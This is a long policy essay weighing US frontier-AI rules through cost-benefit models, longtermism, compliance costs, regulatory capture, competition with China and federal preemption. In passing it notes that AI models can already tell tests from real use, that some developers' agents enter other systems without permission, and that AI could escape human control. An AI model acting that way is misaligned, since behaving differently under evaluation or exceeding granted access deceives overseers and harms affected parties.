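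Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, think that basic laws should rest on reasons that citizens with different moral outlooks could all accept. Strong longtermism would fail that test, but the modest principle that we shouldn't destroy or enslave our descendants might pass, and that principle may be enough to justify AI rules. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) notes that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices, so a legislator could accept it for AI without applying it to every tax or school budget.

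Duties to future generations conflict with democratic values when a rule would burden present voters more than it benefits them. Many AI rules avoid this conflict because people alive now would also die in an extinction. But suppose a long moratorium is worthwhile only if Congress counts people born after 2126, and voters understand this but still oppose it. Congress may try to persuade them, but if it passes the moratorium anyway, they can vote its members out at the next election. Thorstad expects that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001, then let it lapse after its first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

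An official who ignored voters to serve future generations would have no better claim to authority than a company. People in 2226 haven't chosen the official and can't object if their interests are misjudged. A developer could just as easily say that future people want it to build superintelligence quickly so that they can enjoy the benefits.

Future people also have an interest in making their own decisions. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, which might deprive them of something they would want. But a later Congress could repeal the ban, whereas nobody could reverse extinction or a dictatorship that had made rebellion impossible.

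## Survival and the cost of delay for people now alive

A legislator who does not care about people born in 2226 still has a reason to prevent human extinction, because it would kill the 8.3 billion people alive today. Counting only people now alive makes the benefit of preventing extinction smaller, so officials can weigh it much like the benefit of any other safety measure. It also gives more weight to the harm of delay, because people who are old or ill may die waiting for treatments that advanced AI could have provided.

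### The case without future people

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes than the US government does. They consider only disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley calculate from these figures that each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

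They then consider a package of vaccines, pathogen monitoring, nuclear safeguards and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that cut in three steps:

1. It saves about 180,000 American lives on average, since the disaster would kill at least five people in every nine.
2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that US transport officials use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
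3. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes under fairly cautious assumptions, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgment, and at 0.06 points the package would narrowly fail. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Only about $10 billion of the money goes to AI safety and governance, so the argument supports paying for research more directly than it supports regulating developers.

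Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a limited role because it would justify policies so extreme that voters would soon remove any government that tried them. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents could restart civilization.

The extra sacrifice might also achieve little. Many of the best ways to protect the distant future already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. If engineered pathogens pose a 1 percent existential risk, and safer laboratories and early detection would each halve whatever risk remains, the first measure adopted removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

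Longtermists can still persuade people to pay for their descendants' survival. If Americans were each willing to give $5 a year, Shulman and Thornley think the government should spend that $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A critic could answer that even people who aren't longtermists can think it would be especially terrible for their own generation to end humanity, and that adding up individual deaths doesn't account for this.

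### What a statistical life measures

The value of preventing extinction is enormous even if only Americans count. There are about 340 million of them. At the official $13 million per life, cutting the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points is worth

340 million × $13 million × 0.001 ≈ $4.4 trillion,

or about 14 percent of a year's US GDP. A $20 billion rule would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 220,000. When the calculation included 100 trillion future lives, 1 in 65 billion was enough.

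The $13 million is the "value of a statistical life", which measures what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

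This measure becomes unreliable when the risk is large. Someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death usually can't pay $13 million to avoid certain death. Even the 0.1-point cut would cost a family of four $52,000, which many families don't have. The $4.4 trillion is therefore probably more than Americans would pay.

The evidence behind the measure is also in dispute. US agencies rely mainly on studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), which draws on the economist Peter Dorman, denies that there is evidence for such a premium. If that is right, the $13 million figure loses much of its support, but the true value could still be higher, because a worker with few choices may take a dangerous job for very little extra pay.

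### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk, assuming that companies will build advanced AI anyway. He points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person.

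Jones's main calculation assumes that:

- the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1 percent;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part; and
- future generations count for nothing.

Jones's main result is that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing AI risk every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third it was zero, mostly because the risk was low or the spending did little to reduce it. Including future generations equal in number to the present population raised the main result to 29.5 percent.

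These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending a year's GDP would cut the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points, which at $10 million per life is worth $25,000 per person. But a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the spending would cost more than three times its benefit. The mistake seems to come from measuring income in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption. It would affect the simulations too.

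Jones's simpler point still holds, because avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth a great deal. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones wants the United States to spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. At $10 million per life, that would pay for itself if each year's spending cut the risk by about 1 in 11,000, but nobody has measured whether it would. Jones also suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would be a binding rule, though a different kind from an audit or a license.

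Thorstad points out that high risk makes prevention less valuable. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that it also reduces people's incentive to pay for prevention. The paper proposes institutions that make collective decisions more farsighted, such as international coordination on AI safety.

### How much risk growth could justify

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines when AI's benefits are worth a chance of extinction. Jones finds that if AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of killing everyone, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. The threshold of 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

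How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. At a 2 percent annual risk, they shouldn't start in either case.

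In a second version, the risk comes all at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. A higher curvature number means extra income loses its value faster.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited income immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, except in the first row, because extra wealth soon stops making people much better off. Longer life is different because people can weigh the extra years directly against the years they would lose in a catastrophe. Halving the death rate, for example, doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

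Caring more about the long run can strengthen the case for AI, because later generations would also live longer. If the future is discounted much less, income is unlimited and the death rate is halved, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. If lives do not get longer, it falls to about 3 percent at a curvature of 2.

However, Jones's models compare using AI with not using it and leave out the option of waiting until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that option and economic growth from sources other than AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree.

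### Bostrom's case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure aging and most diseases.

Bostrom's simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone whose annual risk of death stayed at a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

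(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

That figure is based on average life expectancy, which is a poor guide to sensible policy here. A gamble with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would take it. Bostrom accepts that few people would even take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The figure also assumes that superintelligence would end aging. If it added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk under the same calculation would be 33 percent.

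A better model includes the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the wait that maximizes life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, there is no reason to wait. The formula gives these waits:

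| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Delaying superintelligence achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if the research is very fast. People who prefer good things sooner should generally wait longer, because they give less weight to the extra centuries of life that superintelligence might bring. But if they also expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now, the same preference can become a reason to hurry.

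Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can directly study a system capable of superintelligence, so it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Test results should determine how long the pause lasts.

The best launch date also varies by person. A 75-year-old with heart failure has much more to lose from a ten-year wait than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors an earlier launch.

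The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this argument dangerous. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and interprets Bostrom as mostly favoring it. Bostrom says his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of it, he added that he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people as the right view all things considered. In a 2003 paper that counted future people, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

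### The price of a year's delay

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths. A year's delay would then cost 20 million lives. Measured in present lives, it would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by at least

20 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points.

If AI would prevent only 2 million deaths a year, a cut of 0.024 points would be enough.

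Counting deaths probably overstates the harm of delay if AI improves medicine without ending aging. Most people who die are old, while extinction would also kill children. If the people AI saved gained 15 years each, and the average person alive has 40 years left, the break-even point falls to 0.09 points. New treatments also need clinical trials, and where trials delay a cure, getting the AI a year earlier may not bring the cure a year earlier.

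### How far the experts disagree

Whether a year's delay could cut the risk by 0.24 points depends partly on how large the risk is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers reports a median of 5 percent in 2023 for extinction or something similar, and 10 percent on one version of the question. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk was 25 percent for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100.

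| Group or person | Estimated risk | Share of the risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 63% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 3% | 8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 5% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | 2.4% |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2026 | 25% | 1% |

The groups answered different questions, which explains some of the gap. Ord and the 2026 group included outcomes that people could survive, such as a permanent loss of human control, and the 2026 figure may include causes other than AI. People who choose to work on existential risk are also likely to think it is high.

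Surveys of AI researchers have problems too. Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording, although AI Impacts replies that four versions of its extinction question got similar answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and other present harms. The 5 percent figure could be right even if the critics are right about priorities.

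Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a reason to doubt their 0.38 percent estimate, but it doesn't show that 25 percent is correct.

### Which rules cause delay

A developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents while it keeps building, so Bostrom's argument doesn't count against disclosure. The cost-benefit argument favors disclosure because it costs so little. A $50 million reporting rule would break even, counting only American lives, if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 88 million.

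An audit needn't delay a model's release if the auditors work while the developer trains the model. If the developer has to wait for the auditors' report before releasing the model, the audit starts to resemble prior approval.

Prior approval delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. If a 30-day review held back all of AI's medical benefits for 30 days, about 1.6 million people would die, and the review would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 5,000 to offset those deaths. The delay would usually cause far fewer deaths, because doctors and scientists could keep using the previous model. An order against one dangerous model would cause fewer still.

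Bostrom's model gives some support to requiring approval before release, since the best policy in the model is to release a system if tests go well and wait if they don't. He thinks allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to write precise enough standards. His argument also favors checking a finished system over slowing the research that leads to it.

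The argument from delay counts most heavily against a moratorium. At 20 million deaths a year, a ten-year moratorium would lead to 200 million deaths. To save as many people now alive, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by 2.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would have to expect the moratorium to remove almost half of it. If the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, even removing it completely wouldn't save enough people now alive to offset the deaths from delay. Bostrom also worries that a pause might come too early to help, exempt the military or become permanent.

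Far fewer people would die during a moratorium if it allowed weaker AI to keep improving medicine. Bostrom accepts that good anti-aging treatments would make a much longer wait for superintelligence worthwhile, since most people could then expect to live to see it. If the aim is to benefit people now alive, a ban limited to superintelligence is therefore easier to defend than a pause that also covers the models researchers use to find new drugs.

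## Innovation, incumbents and international competition

Opponents of AI rules say that they stifle innovation, protect the largest companies from competitors, help China catch up, and become unworkable when fifty states each write their own. They raise many of the same objections to a ban on superintelligence and to a duty to publish a safety framework, though a ban would be far more burdensome. These objections challenge the third premise, that a rule protects the public enough to justify its burdens. They apply whatever the rule is for, because an audit takes the same number of hours whether Congress orders it to prevent an epidemic or to protect people born 200 years from now.

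### What compliance costs

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. New York's fullest duties now apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so that cost would be about 0.11 percent of revenue for a developer at the threshold.

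This method is rough because language models lack information about how a developer's safety team spends its time. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, treats the models' disagreement as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. The estimates are also based on an early version of the bill, which included mandatory audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. The state later dropped both. On the other hand, an estimate in hours may miss auditors' fees and the computing power that tests require. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company with full duties.

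A rule this cheap doesn't have to achieve much to justify its cost. If a dozen developers each spent $562,000 a year, the rule would cost $6.7 million annually. Under the break-even test, it would pay for itself if it prevented 0.1 percent of a $1 trillion harm that had a 0.7 percent chance of happening each year.

Estimates of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act look much larger. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 percent estimate dates from 2021, before the draft Act had any duties for general-purpose models. It was a worst case for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, whose developers had none of the required safeguards. The two estimates match only for a system that costs about €2.4 million. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions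 or billions of dollars, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so applying the 17 percent to them would be a mistake.

Expensive rules can also fail to provide the protection they are meant to. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have an incentive to avoid as much of the AI Act as possible because compliance is expensive, and to obey the letter of it because the fines are heavy. If a company redesigns a hiring tool just enough to escape the high-risk category, it pays for the redesign but job applicants are no safer.

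SB 53 probably adds little to the largest developers' costs. They can meet its reporting duties with the system cards or model cards they already publish, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis doesn't establish the added cost to developers because it covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower protections.

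Delay is far more expensive than paperwork. If a review holds back a product that earns $1 billion a year for 30 days, the developer loses about $82 million, almost 150 times Rinehart's highest figure. Uncertainty can also keep products off a market. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-capable models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its complaint was mainly about data protection law. The innovation objection is therefore weak against disclosure but much stronger against prior approval or rules so vague that a company can't tell whether it may release a product.

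AI could make compliance cheaper. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents, which would change the balance of costs and benefits of regulation. Automated compliance would also require trusting AI to report honestly on AI, and models can already distinguish some tests from real use.

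### Whether the costs reach smaller companies

Most AI startups have no duties under the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies aren't frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers in New York's, such as an exemption for academic research at universities.

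A developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, such as publishing a transparency report when it releases the model. A company that can pay for a training run of that size can afford the report.

It is less clear whether a startup that downloads a frontier model and retrains it has a frontier model of its own. Both laws count the computing power used for fine-tuning and modifications together with that used for the original training, so the startup might have to ask a lawyer.

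The laws may also reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Part of this comes from better hardware, which lets smaller companies afford 10^26 operations, so the laws would burden companies that may pose little risk by then. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let smaller companies reach the same ability with fewer operations, so some that may pose a lot of risk would stay below the threshold and be exempt.

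Much broader laws do reach ordinary businesses. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The state's water board warned that the bill might cover even Excel workbooks. People who cite the cost of "AI regulation" often have laws like this in mind, but these figures are of very little use for estimating the cost of SB 53.

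### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or part of it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Governments can do things for a company that it can't do for itself, such as keeping competitors out of its market. In return, companies offer votes and campaign money, which politicians need. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

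The public loses these contests because each person has little at stake. If a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each and gives five companies $100 million each, all five will hire lobbyists, and hardly any customers will write a letter.

Under Stigler's theory, large developers might obtain AI rules that keep newcomers out, or weaken rules that would cost them money. The record so far fits the second danger better.

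The American laws spare small companies, whereas rules designed to exclude newcomers would burden them most. New York narrowed its law to match California's, replacing a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue threshold and reducing its penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The revenue threshold helps a new company that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing. It is less good for safety, because such a company can still build a dangerous model.

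Fixed costs slightly favor large companies, even if nobody intends it. The $562,000 is 0.11 percent of a $500 million company's revenue and about 0.001 percent of a $50 billion company's. Neither share is large enough to determine which companies survive. Having to wait a year for a license could be enough, and OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

There is more evidence that proposed rules have been weakened. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York legislators removed a requirement to hire outside auditors after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes the power to shut a model down completely, which was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047.

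Opponents of the RAISE Act also spent heavily. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry campaign group put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. According to a news summary by AllMind, Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million, planned to spend millions against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act. The fund's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

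Supporters of AI regulation have also spent money on political campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose limits on state AI laws. With companies and campaigners funding both sides, it is hard to attribute the outcome to one industry's spending.

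Companies that ask for regulation may sincerely want it, but they may also hope to replace a strict rule with a mild one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that all three leading developers have published blueprints for federal law. The paper proposes using the companies' expertise to inform the standards but leaving the final decision to the government. To do this, the government needs officials who can check what the companies tell them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the annual budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing center, at $15 million and proposed raising it to $100 million.

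A rule can make its sponsor richer and still be good for everyone else. In 1986 DuPont, then the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them and expected to sell the substitutes. The resulting treaty was good for DuPont, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

In the payoff table for two AI firms, a fine for cutting safety precautions raises each firm's expected profit from $1 billion to $4 billion and makes accidents less likely. The firms' gain is therefore not proof of regulatory capture, and rejecting the rule because of it would leave people outside the firms less safe.

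A useful question about a safety rule is whether the part that helps its sponsor also protects the public. A requirement to test whether models could help someone build biological weapons may favor a developer that already has a biosecurity team, but the tests can still find a danger. A requirement that developers have ten years' experience would favor the same company without detecting any danger.

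### Competition with China

The argument that AI rules would help China goes like this:

1. The most capable AI will give a country large military and economic advantages.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to take the lead.
3. Binding rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
4. China wouldn't slow down in return.
5. The public would be worse off if China led.
6. So the United States shouldn't impose the rules.

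The Trump administration has relied on a version of this argument since 2025. CSIS describes the administration's policy as aimed at winning the AI race, above all against China. The administration's AI Action Plan begins with a demand to remove burdensome rules.

The first two steps are plausible. Models that find software flaws are useful to a military, and several Chinese companies build models not far behind the American ones. China's position also depends on things that safety rules don't affect, such as its electricity supply, its engineers and its access to advanced chips, which the United States restricts.

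Whether the third step holds depends on the rule. If American developers were eight months ahead, a one-year moratorium would erase their lead. A 30-day review before each release would delay them by one month in total, rather than one month per model, because they could train the next model while officials tested the last. Publishing a safety framework would not delay them. Anyone who uses the argument against SB 53 has to explain how a few thousand hours of paperwork could determine which of two countries leads.

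China's own rules complicate the fourth step. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules. If a service could influence public opinion, as most general chatbots could, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works much like approval before release, and hundreds of services have completed the process. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

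China's AI rules are stricter than anything American chatbot companies face, but they mainly govern content, which must uphold "core socialist values". The 2023 measures exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could run a dangerous internal test without breaking the rules. China's national safety framework discusses loss of control and weapons, but compliance is voluntary. China does regulate AI, but it is fair to doubt that it binds its developers on catastrophic risk.

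China's experience is also evidence against the third step. Its companies stayed close to the frontier while the government screened their public releases, though they might have done better without the screening.

The fifth step depends on which danger someone fears most. If it is a government using AI to control people, it matters a great deal which government leads. But if it is AI escaping human control, nobody in either country benefits from an American company being the first to lose control of its model.

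The best reply to this argument is that unsafe models weaken the country that builds them. A thief who copies a model's weights can quickly catch up with its developer, and weight security was where companies scored worst on their White House commitments. A rule that made them fix this would help the American lead more than the paperwork would hurt it. A developer whose agents enter other companies' systems without permission is also a poor supplier for an army. Representative Erin Houchin made this case for the FRONTIER Act in the announcement from Representative Lori Trahan's office, saying that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that the country needs both to stay ahead of its adversaries.

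This reply supports security requirements, testing and incident reports, but it doesn't justify a moratorium that only one country observes. Supporters of a moratorium would need China to accept similar limits and let someone verify them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent for such an agreement, though not for verification, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

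### One federal standard or many state laws

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, point out that frontier models are built in one state and used in all of them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough".

Critics also worry about a patchwork of state rules. If fifty states each passed a different law that took 2,810 hours to follow, a company would need 140,500 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $28 million, or 5.6 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. So far the patchwork is mostly a forecast. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois overlap so much that a developer can meet most of the requirements of all three with the same documents. Where the laws differ, it can usually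 follow the strictest, for instance by reporting every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline.

Bullock gives a better reason for a federal law: the federal government can do things the states can't. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, so the requirements depend on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards". California can't make xAI expand a safety framework that Bullock calls "barebones". A federal department could set minimum standards for both audits and safety frameworks and enforce them nationwide. Bullock adds that expertise takes years to build, so the government should start building it before the need is urgent.

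One argument for state laws is that the country can learn from them. CSIS describes the states as laboratories that have shown which duties legislators will accept, and Bullock notes that Obernolte and Trahan's draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. States have also acted while Congress has not.

Both camps overstate their democratic argument. If Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, it takes the decision away from the only public bodies that have made one. But Congress represents every American, and a frontier model endangers people in all fifty states. Californians are about 12 percent of the population. If their legislature forces developers to change how they train a model, the change also affects people in Texas, who had no vote on it, because nobody trains a separate model for each state. The principle that everyone affected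 should have a say therefore favors Congress, as long as Congress makes a decision of its own.

In 2025 the federal budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rule to replace them, until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump pursued a similar aim with an order to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with AI laws he considered "onerous". A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to override them.

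In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national AI framework that would override existing and future state laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft the same month, which would override at least some of those laws but preserve some state consumer protection powers.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, offered the states more in exchange. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would also have created federal duties on transparency and incidents, with audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have helped enforce these duties.

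Few people liked the trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, an industry group that generally supported the effort, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

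One problem with the draft was that nobody knew how many state laws it would cancel. Bullock writes that no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and expects courts to look at a state law's effect rather than its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on child safety in chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the model. Bullock thinks the draft had the best federal safety provisions yet proposed, but that passing it as written would do more harm than good. The three-year ban would have covered the period when states were most likely to need new laws.

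Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The changes won over some critics, including the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would preempt state safeguards. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a measure that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan reported.

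By November the disagreement was largely about whether federal duties should be a maximum, as in the FRONTIER Act as introduced, or a minimum, as in the SAFE AI Act outline.

A federal minimum lets states keep experimenting, and it limits the damage if Congress passes a weak law and never returns to it. But the strictest state could still end up setting the rule for the whole country. A federal maximum avoids that, but its effectiveness depends on the agency that enforces it. If the Commerce Department neglected its duties, New York could not step in, even if its own officials were ready to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise in which federal law would displace state law only for the specific functions that Congress takes on, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and only once a strong federal system is in place.
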